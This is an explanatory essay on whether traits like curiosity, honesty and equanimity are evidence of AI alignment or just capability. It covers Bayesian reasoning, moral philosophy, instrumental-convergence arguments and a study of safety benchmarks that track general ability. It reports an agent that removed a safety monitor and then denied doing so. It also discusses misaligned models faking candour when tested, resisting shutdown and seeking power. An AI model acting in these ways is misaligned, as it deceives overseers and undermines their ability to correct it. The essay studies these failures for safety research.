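# Which Proposed AI Virtues Are Capabilities and Which Indicate Alignment

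## What it takes for a trait to be evidence of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to have the goals and dispositions that its developers, and the people it affects, would want it to have. A system that has them is aligned, and one whose goals or dispositions conflict with them is misaligned, however able it is. Researchers distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do if it tries, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. A locksmith and a burglar may be equally good at opening locks, but a householder cares mostly about how likely each is to break in.

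Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot look up a system's goals in its code and have to infer them, largely from behaviour. They might look for virtues such as curiosity, level-headedness, honesty and kindness, which make a system sound safe, but some of these traits would help a system reach almost any goal, good or bad. A capable misaligned system would have those traits too, so finding them is very weak evidence of alignment.

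### The virtues on offer

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has the shortest list. He told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that the three most important things for AI are "truth and beauty and curiosity" (Newsio, *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI*, 2025). His reasoning is partly that an AI without a strict commitment to truth will absorb the lies it finds online. His larger hope is that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to keep humans in it.

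Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put more weight on character than its rivals have. It first added "character training" with Claude 3, to instill traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. In January 2026 it released an updated "constitution" for Claude, which staff had earlier called the "soul" document. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) describes the constitution's purpose as training the model to reason about values in situations nobody anticipated. A LessWrong post, *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"*, lists 55 virtues found in the document. The list begins with harmlessness, benevolence, helpfulness and deference to correction, and later includes honesty and compassion as well as rationality, curiosity, foresight and equanimity.

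OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains these values. Honesty, for instance, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

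The same revision removed some virtues. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that "be curious" and "love humanity" no longer have their own sections, and that "kindness" is gone. OpenAI described the cuts as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style, and would have given both sections more prominence. Neither OpenAI nor Mowshowitz seems to have considered treating the two traits differently, although eagerness to learn and care for people could be very different as evidence of alignment.

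All of these lists are aspirations. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Only a week before publishing the new version, OpenAI had admitted that an agent it was running got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards claimed that it hadn't.

### The test

A trait indicates alignment only if an aligned system is likelier to have it than an equally capable misaligned one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Write A for "the system is aligned", M for "the system is misaligned" and T for "the system has the trait". Then:

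P(A given T) / P(M given T) = [P(A) / P(M)] × [P(T given A) / P(T given M)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the system is aligned divided by its probability if the system is misaligned. A ratio of 1 doesn't change the observer's odds that the system is aligned. The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the trait is as evidence of alignment.

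Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system is aligned. The rates below are invented for illustration, because nobody has a census of aligned and misaligned systems from which to calculate real ones.

| What the observer looks for | Aligned systems that show it | Misaligned systems that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of alignment if it appears | Chance of alignment if it doesn't |
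|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at planning | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Candour about its own mistakes | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| The same candour, put on for a test | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | about 53% | about 33% |

Planning skill is nearly universal in both aligned and misaligned systems, so observing it doesn't change the probability that a system is aligned. The fact that 95% of aligned systems plan well is evidence only if fewer misaligned systems do. Observing candour triples the odds of alignment, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 75%, but one of 10% to only 25%.

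Comparing equally capable systems matters as much as the ratio. If strong systems plan well and weak ones do not, comparing a strong aligned model with a batch of weak misaligned ones will make planning look like an excellent sign of alignment, when it only separates strong models from weak ones. A developer who makes this mistake could unintentionally engage in safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

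### Having a trait and displaying it

The last row of the table differs from the one above it in one respect. As before, 30% of the misaligned systems are candid by disposition, but another 50% now act candid when they notice that somebody is checking. The observer now sees only whether a system appears candid, and that appearance raises the probability that it is aligned by about three percentage points. Its absence is still a useful warning, because the probability falls to 33% if a system does not even appear candid when examined.

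In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy there as safely as an adult. The customers get honest service, but they have no reason to think the shopkeeper acts from principles of honesty, because in a busy market a reputation for fair prices is profitable. Aristotle had already distinguished just acts from just people in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Someone may do everything the law orders, but do it unwillingly, in ignorance, or for some further purpose. To be good, a person has to choose such acts for their own sake.

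Training makes the difficulty worse, because developers use reward to shape what a model does. David Hume observed in *Of natural abilities*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reward and punishment can change moral qualities, "or at least the actions, that proceed from them". Machine training, too, may change the actions without changing the qualities behind them. A commenter under *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"* imagines a model in training that faces a simulated suicidal user, recognises the exercise, and guesses that the trainers want it to recommend a helpline. It gives that answer while privately wishing it could do more. The reward then strengthens the answer and whatever thought produced it. The commenter points out that the private attitude that survives could be kinder than the one displayed, or it could be malicious. This is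 a conjecture about training, not an experiment, but it shows how a model with either attitude could have a perfect record of good answers.

A propensity test is meant to measure what a system does when it could do otherwise. Once the system recognises the test and has a reason to pass it, the result shows only that the system can produce the right behaviour, which is a fact about capability. Under a rule in OpenAI's new Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. Tests would be more informative if a model followed this rule faithfully, but they would also have to establish whether it follows the rule when unobserved.

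Observing more traits does not solve this problem, because the displays are not independent. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would have a combined ratio of about 3.2 and raise a 50% probability of alignment to roughly 76%. But a misaligned system that fakes candour because it is being examined will fake patience and modesty for the same reason. If the same 80% of misaligned systems fake all ten traits, and the same 90% of aligned systems show all ten, the ten tests together raise the probability only to 53%, the same as one test.

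### Indicators, requirements and amplifiers

People arguing for a particular AI virtue often conflate three claims: that the trait indicates alignment, that alignment requires it, and that it makes a system better at whatever it does.

Requirements of alignment are the easiest traits to mistake for indicators of it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) surveys, gives an example from first aid. Someone who means well but has never bothered to learn the basics shows a lack of charity, because they are easy to learn and a person who really cared would have learned them. So benevolence requires some competence. Similarly, a model cannot be faithful to human intent unless it understands what people mean. But a swindler needs that understanding too. Nearly every capable system, aligned or not, will pass a test of it,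 so passing barely changes the odds that a system is aligned, though failing lowers them.

A trait can indicate alignment without being required for it. Suppose 40% of aligned systems have some habit and only 4% of equally capable misaligned ones do. The likelihood ratio is 10, so finding the habit raises an observer's probability that a system is aligned from 50% to 91%, even though most aligned systems lack it. Not finding the habit lowers the probability only from 50% to 38%.

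Other traits are amplifiers, which make a system more effective whether it is aligned or misaligned. Hume lists many human examples, including industry, perseverance, patience and vigilance, and thinks people value them only for their advantage in the conduct of life. He adds that able people also matter more to everyone else: "Both his friendship and enmity are of moment." Amplifiers therefore make a system's alignment matter more, since they are good in an aligned system and bad in a misaligned one, but finding them doesn't change how likely the system is to be aligned.

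A trait can belong under two of these headings. Good judgement, for example, is plausibly both a requirement and an amplifier. That may be why so many lists of AI virtues include it, and why including it does so little to help distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones.

### The coolness of a villain

The *Groundwork* opens its first section with the claim that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Kant allows that intelligence, wit, judgement, courage and perseverance are desirable in many respects, but says they can all become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is bad. He says the same of moderation, self-control and calm deliberation, the traits that look most like moral achievements. A villain's coolness makes the villain "far more dangerous" and more abominable. On Kant's account, equanimity, which is one of the 55 entries in the catalogue of Claude's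 virtues, amplifies the will it serves, whether good or bad.

Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to find and carry out the steps that lead to any given goal. It deserves praise if the goal is noble and is ruthless if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires judging correctly which goals are worth pursuing. Aristotle holds that wickedness distorts this judgment, so nobody can be practically wise without being good.

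Hume, by contrast, calls it "merely a dispute of words" whether natural abilities such as good sense are virtues, because abilities and moral virtues are both mental qualities that win love and esteem. Attfield (1971), in *Talents, Abilities and Virtues*, notes that Hume's opponents thought the distinction very important. For alignment, the distinction does matter, as the opponents thought, even though Hume is right that people admire brilliance much as they admire kindness. That similarity is dangerous because an observer who finds a model impressive may feel much the same as one who finds it good, but only the second has learned something about what the model will do.

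Foot considers a murderer who acts without fear. People will say that the murder took courage, but they hesitate to call it a courageous act. Foot explains this hesitation by comparing virtues to poisons, in a passage that the 2009 blog post *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* quotes. Arsenic is a poison even if it does not act as one on some occasion, and courage is a virtue even if it does not operate as one in the murderer. A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that a Nazi who dies for the cause has something admirable, which is simply the virtue of courage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter reading of Foot, in which courage is mastery of fear in the pursuit of good ends and the murderer has only something like daring.

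### If a virtue needs good ends

The stricter reading suggests a reply to the whole worry. Perhaps a trait counts as a virtue only when it serves good ends, so a misaligned system cannot be courageous, wise, or even curious in the sense that matters. If so, no misaligned system has any virtues, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and finding a single virtue is enough to show that a system is aligned.

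This may well be right as a point about words, but it doesn't help an observer identify courage. The observer can see that the murderer has mastered fear, but both good and bad people can do that. To call it courage, the observer must already know what the murderer is after. The "phronesis" in the catalogue of Claude's virtues is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, and it has the same problem. An examiner who scores a model highly for judgement has measured cleverness. To certify practical wisdom, the examiner would first have to establish that the model's ends are good, which is what the virtue was supposed to show.

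The looser reading, based on the arsenic comparison, does no better. On this reading, the murderer is courageous, and courage *characteristically* produces good action. That may be true of human beings, but it is a claim about how often the trait and good ends go together in one population, and it would have to be checked again in another. Foot would probably agree, since Foot thinks a virtue corrects a tendency that people generally have, so what counts as a virtue depends "on what human nature is like". We learn something about a person from their courage partly because fear is hard to master. A language model may have no fear to master, in which case its steadiness under threat would not be an achievement.

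The reply is right that we should look for a system's ends, and Kant offers a way to do so. The shopkeeper's honesty doesn't reveal his motive because he would charge the same price whether he cared about honesty or profit. Kant therefore turns to cases where the other motives are gone, such as a philanthropist whose own sorrow has extinguished all his sympathy but who still helps people. Kant's standard for moral worth is stricter than alignment needs. He would give no moral credit to a system that helped people because it liked helping them, but that motive would be good enough for alignment. His method still applies, because an observation can distinguish two motives only when they would lead to different acts.

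Mowshowitz complains that several of the new Spec's illustrations have overdetermined answers, so they teach a model nothing about hard cases. Overdetermined answers would also make them poor tests of alignment, because a misaligned system would get them right too. In a useful test, showing the trait would require a misaligned system to give up something it wants, and the system wouldn't expect a larger reward for passing.

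## Why agents with very different goals would develop the same traits

To design such a test, an examiner needs to know which traits a misaligned system would have anyway and which would hinder its goals. Nobody can list every goal it might have, but theorists can ask what would help achieve nearly all of them. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) will pursue many of the same means. People usually use it to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but it also helps predict which traits will be poor evidence of alignment.

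### From a chess robot to a list of drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

The robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and it can change its own software. A better search algorithm would help in every future game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. But a careless change might alter its goals and make it behave badly forever by its present standards, so it also has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything. If it likes both chess and checkers, it has to weigh one against the other. Omohundro expects it to do this with a utility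 function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, and to remove any inconsistencies that would waste its resources.

A robot whose goal is to play chess would guard its utility function against change, because it would play less chess if it stopped caring about it. It would also resist being turned off because, as Omohundro put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), "being turned off means that you play no chess". And it would want more space, time, energy and matter so that it could play more or better chess. The same reasoning applies to other goals. A robot that wanted to cure malaria would have the same reasons to learn, plan carefully and stay switched on.

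The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He describes five kinds of convergent means and pairs the thesis with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because pursuing a means need not involve any urge. Most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, but they file one because tax trouble would interfere with most other things they want.

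The table compares Bostrom's five instrumental values with Omohundro's drives. The creativity drive comes from Omohundro's earlier paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), and the exploration and information-gathering drives come from a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

| Convergent means | Omohundro | Bostrom | What an admirer might call it |
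|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking better | Self-improvement, rational behaviour | Cognitive enhancement | Rationality |
| Learning about the world | Exploration, information-gathering | Information, under cognitive enhancement | Curiosity, truth-seeking |
| Knowing oneself | Self-modelling, clear goals | No separate entry | Self-knowledge |
| Keeping the same goals | Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity | Steadfastness |
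| Making better tools | Efficiency, creativity | Technological perfection | Inventiveness |
| Staying in operation | Self-protection | Self-preservation | Caution |
| Having more to work with | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Industry, perhaps |

The last column includes several proposed AI virtues, but not kindness or honesty toward others. Even the admirable traits in that column can lead to harmful behavior. The 2013 restatement describes systems acquiring information through trade and better sensors, but also through spying and breaking in. Measuring only how eagerly a system learns would not distinguish a system that builds better sensors from one that breaks in.

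Bostrom qualifies nearly every item. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as with the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it attaches itself permanently to a suitable rock and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom also lists scientific curiosity, alongside benevolence and humility, among the *final* values that we can't assume a superintelligence would have. So curiosity is convergent only as a means to other goals. An agent that values knowledge for its own sake would investigate many of the same things as one that values it only as a means, and they would differ mainly over knowledge that is of no other use to them.

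Goal preservation has exceptions too, and one is relevant to the moral virtues. An agent may lose good deals if potential partners can't trust it, so it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Trustworthiness could then be convergent, but only among agents that can inspect one another and have something to offer.

### Counting the goals

"Almost any goal" is a claim about proportions, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to measure them. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Each process has a finite set of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

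In a simpler version of their main example, a robot can either switch itself off for good or open a door and settle in one of two rooms.

```
          +-- switch off ----- Off
Start ----+
          |                   +-- Library
          +-- open the door --+
                              +-- Garden
```

Suppose the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run. Its best policy is then to go to whichever of the three final states has the highest reward and stay there. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them:

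| Off | Library | Garden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Open the door |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Open the door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Open the door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Open the door |

Opening the door is best in four cases out of six, and with nine rooms behind the door it would be best in nine cases out of ten. This is because most of the states that could be the robot's favourite lie behind the door. The robot doesn't value opening doors or surviving for its own sake in any of these cases.

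The proof of the general result relies on swapping rewards. Take any reward function that makes switching off best, and exchange the rewards for Off and Library. The new function makes opening the door best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so each function that favours switching off has its own counterpart that favours the door. Functions that make the garden best also favour the door, and they have no counterparts that favour switching off. Turner and colleagues prove that the argument holds whenever the long-run outcomes available through one action include a relabelled copy of those available through another, provided that the agent has no other way to reach either set. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.

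They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The average runs over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 when it is off, because it has to take whatever reward that state has. Once the robot is through the door, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

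Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the score with an arbitrary reward function. Staying alive is still the better strategy under most such functions, because death leads only to a single "game over" screen, while survival keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes possible.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can see in full, and an agent that follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do outside toy problems. The options also have to match up under relabelling, though Turner and colleagues think that many structured environments come close enough. Even then, gaining more power can be the worse choice. In one small environment they construct, an action leads to more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time. They say they have not proved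 that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Useful for a goal, or actually pursued?

Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad (2026) objects to this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To argue that convergence would lead to catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems care so little about such things that they would disempower humanity to achieve their other goals.

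I̶t̶ seems right that usefulness alone can't establish this.

But a trait can be a poor indicator of alignment on the much weaker assumption that agents with very different goals would develop it. Thorstad won't rob the bank, but he hopes to be paid every month, and bank robbers presumably would too. Learning and careful planning are like drawing a salary, since few goals or scruples conflict with them.

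Thorstad next objects to counting states. Thorstad replaces the robot's single Off state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the robot can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. In that case, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent would do. I think this objection succeeds against raw counting.

 

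The case for convergence has to rest instead on differences that agents with real goals would care about, such as whether anybody cures malaria.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) is a more direct attack. Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires about how the whole history of the world might go. For any two complete plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if it survives in only one of them. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires unchanged, and making choices that allow more choices later. But these biases don't amount to Bostrom's list. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires that commits to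 a whole plan at the outset is more likely to choose roulette first.

One possible reply uses the example of the robot at the door. The robot is equally likely to prefer Off or the library, as Gallow's result implies, yet opening the door is its best first move in two thirds of cases. Convergence depends on how many of the *best* plans start with the same step, and even odds between any two plans don't settle that. The roulette case also depends on desires that treat similar histories as unrelated. An agent that values winning one game of chess will probably value winning another, and it has to be alive to do so.

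Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and have randomly generated goals. If one branch of a decision tree offers every gamble another offers, plus some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the branch with more gambles. If that branch extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Free information never takes options away, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't.

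Most real choices open some options and close others, though, so which branch an agent prefers can depend on its goals. Suppose, in an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, that there are ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first branch, because it guarantees success and the second succeeds only about 92% of the time. If the agent wants only one outcome, it prefers the second branch, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Neither branch gives more power regardless of the goal. Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little about agents in a world with many rivals, but more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

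Nate Sharadin, whom Tarsney cites as a broader sceptic, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts undermine its alarming conclusions.

### Nobody draws a model's goals from a hat

All this counting treats an AI's goals as random, but developers train a model towards particular goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though this may be hard. Tarsney also offers no argument that real AI goals will be close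 to random.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood that people wouldn't accept every means of finding a cure, but it is weak evidence about the model's goals, because a capable misaligned model would have good reason to give the same answer.

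The objection from training probably defeats attempts to estimate the chance of an AI takeover by counting reward functions. It does less to weaken the claim that misaligned systems would share many traits with aligned ones. That claim requires only that knowledge and planning would serve the misaligned goals that training might actually produce. Training may even strengthen the claim, because developers reward models for solving hard problems. A model would acquire the habits that solve them whether or not it also acquired the goals its developers wanted, and it would not need to reason that those habits were useful.

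Training could also make the nicer traits weaker evidence of alignment. If developers reward every model for politeness and deference, a misaligned model may be polite and deferential just because it was trained to be.

### An agent that tries to be a good friend

The classic argument concerns agents that want to bring about outcomes. An agent might instead try to embody certain virtues, which seems closer to the aim of Anthropic's character training. The debate over whether such agents would also develop the same traits is recent and mostly informal.

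The appeal of aiming for virtues is clearest when developers narrowly miss their target. If they want an AI that maximises human flourishing and get one that maximises something slightly different, taking over the world might be an excellent first step towards its goal. It is much harder to see why an AI that was meant to be a loyal friend, but came out slightly different, would need to take over the world.

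Sceptics answer that power helps with virtue as well. An agent devoted to equality could gather enough power to impose equality on everyone. But this assumes that the agent wants as much equality as possible. An agent could instead try to treat others as equals in everything it does, in which case seizing power over them would already be a failure. So the debate depends largely on whether a virtue-driven agent maximises its virtue over time or just acts on it now. Nobody seems to have a general recipe for building the second kind, comparable to the rule "choose the action with the highest expected utility", and some doubt that one exists. Another worry is that people will want help with tasks that make power useful. An agent acting as a good friend needs only a little money and some cooperation to plan a birthday party, but it may find that a great deal of power would help if people ask it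 to defend them against hostile AI systems.

Tarsney also considers an agent with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. If such agents are possible, no goal is certain to attract every agent. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so power might remain convergent on balance. Developers, however, can try to instil the aversion through training and have no reason to instil the attraction.

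Virtue-driven agents would still need most of the abilities on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Even the party planner has to know what the friend likes, anticipate problems and reason well about the budget. An AI loyal to the wrong person would need the same abilities, so they wouldn't indicate alignment in virtue-driven agents either. That AI might also have little need for power of its own, so it could decline power when tested and still be badly misaligned.

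### What a misaligned agent would have to give up

A simple model shows how the evidence depends on what a misaligned agent gives up by displaying a trait. Let g be what the agent expects to gain from the display, such as trust or wider access, and let c be how much the display sets back its own goals. A calculating agent displays the trait whenever g is greater than c. For a convergent trait like careful planning, c is usually negative, because planning helps the agent even when nobody is watching. Nearly all capable misaligned agents will therefore have the trait, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. As c rises above g for more of them, fewer display the trait, and the ratio goes up.

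A behavior is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned agent has to give up more than an aligned one to do it. A long and tedious proof takes both the same effort, so completing one isn't evidence of either's goals. An aligned system gives up little by reporting a hidden flaw in its own work, because it wants people to know about the flaw. If a misaligned system planted the flaw, reporting it means abandoning its plan.

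An agent with good goals can still fail such tests. The robot that wants to cure malaria has a reason to resist shutdown, just as the chess robot does. To pass, it would also need corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown even when that sets back its other goals.

If the convergence argument is right, curiosity, coherent preferences and accurate beliefs should be about as common in misaligned systems as in equally capable aligned ones. Admitting to sabotage, giving up access and accepting correction should be rarer in misaligned systems, especially when they have a lot to lose and don't expect compliance to get them something better later.

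## Safety benchmarks that rise with general ability

If the convergence argument is right, tests of knowledge and reasoning should separate strong models from weak ones, whatever goals the models have. A crude way to check this is to compare models' general capability with their scores on the many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) that researchers describe as measures of safety. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a high score may reflect only a model's capability.

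*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. About half of the benchmarks tracked general ability closely.

### One number for ability

Ren and colleagues first needed a single measure of each model's general ability. They put the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU (academic knowledge), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

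They could then have averaged each row. Instead they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component, and a model's capability score is its weighted total:

capability score = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂

Here B₁ to B₁₂ are the model's rescaled benchmark scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. The component captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text. So one number summarises most of the differences between models on these tests. The choice of weights probably matters little. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), adamk suspects that a plain average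 would give very similar results.

Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the models' capability scores with their scores on each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. The table shows how it works with five invented models. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 the lowest.

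| Model | Capability | Moral quiz | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 (1) | 41 (1) | 72 (4) | 80 (5) |
| B | −2 (2) | 55 (3) | 40 (1) | 60 (3) |
| C | 0 (3) | 52 (2) | 65 (3) | 71 (4) |
| D | 1 (4) | 70 (4) | 78 (5) | 45 (1) |
| E | 5 (5) | 88 (5) | 51 (2) | 50 (2) |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |

When there are no ties, the formula is:

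ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. On the moral quiz, only B and C are out of order, each by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For flattery, they add up to 36, so ρ is −0.8, which means the stronger models mostly give in more. Raising E's capability score from 5 to 50 would not change either value of ρ, because E would still rank first.

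Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. They also calculated each benchmark's correlation with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, across the 21 chat models for which they could find or estimate it.

### What went up and what went down

These are the results for chat models on some of the main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a safe score requires | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
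|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer to a rival model's | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Deciding on loans, scholarships and the like without regard to race, age or gender | 33.2% | 34.2% |
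| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding common American stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous half | Not filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventures without grabbing power or doing harm | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% among the chat models. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

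The paper's appendix lists how strongly each of the 12 capability benchmarks correlates with the capability score, from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA. ETHICS, at 82.2%, is almost as good a measure of general ability as MMLU, at 83.2%, even though MMLU is one of the benchmarks used to define the score and ETHICS is not.

Ren and colleagues describe the MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy correlations with general ability as low, but the sycophancy figure of −66.8% means that more capable chat models were usually more sycophantic. An examiner who treated low sycophancy as a sign of alignment, without allowing for ability, would tend to choose the weakest models. When comparing models of different strength, a strong negative correlation is as much of a problem as a strong positive one.

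### Knowing and doing

Ren and colleagues suggest that the moral benchmarks may split because some measure knowledge and others measure behaviour. ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise what people consider right and wrong. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave, and a model can flatter users even when it knows that flattery is a fault.

The same split can occur within a single benchmark. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the story doesn't contain enough information to tell, and a model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on ambiguous questions like this one have a correlation of −37.3% with capability. In the other half of BBQ, the story contains the answer, and the correlation is 76.8%. That half was meant as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues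 complain that prominent developers such as Google DeepMind have reported it as a safety result.

How a benchmark is scored also affects how closely it tracks capability. Ren and colleagues also had models write their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions. Among chat models, the share of true answers had a correlation of only 32.8% with capability, partly because "I have no comment" counts as true. The correlation rose to 72.9% when the score also accounted for whether answers were informative, since giving a true and useful answer takes much more knowledge than avoiding false statements. Similarly, two standard measures of calibration, applied to the same test, have correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy.

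But the pattern has exceptions. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues count ignorance as safe here, so safety scores on the biosecurity part fall as capability rises, with a correlation of −87.5%. The section of ETHICS on deontology (duties and rules) has a correlation of only 38.8%. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are harder to classify because they record how a model behaves, but people and AI judges both tend to prefer competent answers.

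Scores on knowledge tests generally correlate closely with general ability, positively or negatively depending on whether the knowledge counts as safe. Scores on propensity tests have no such regular relationship with ability. Ren and colleagues themselves say that nobody should rely on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

### A correlation is not a likelihood ratio

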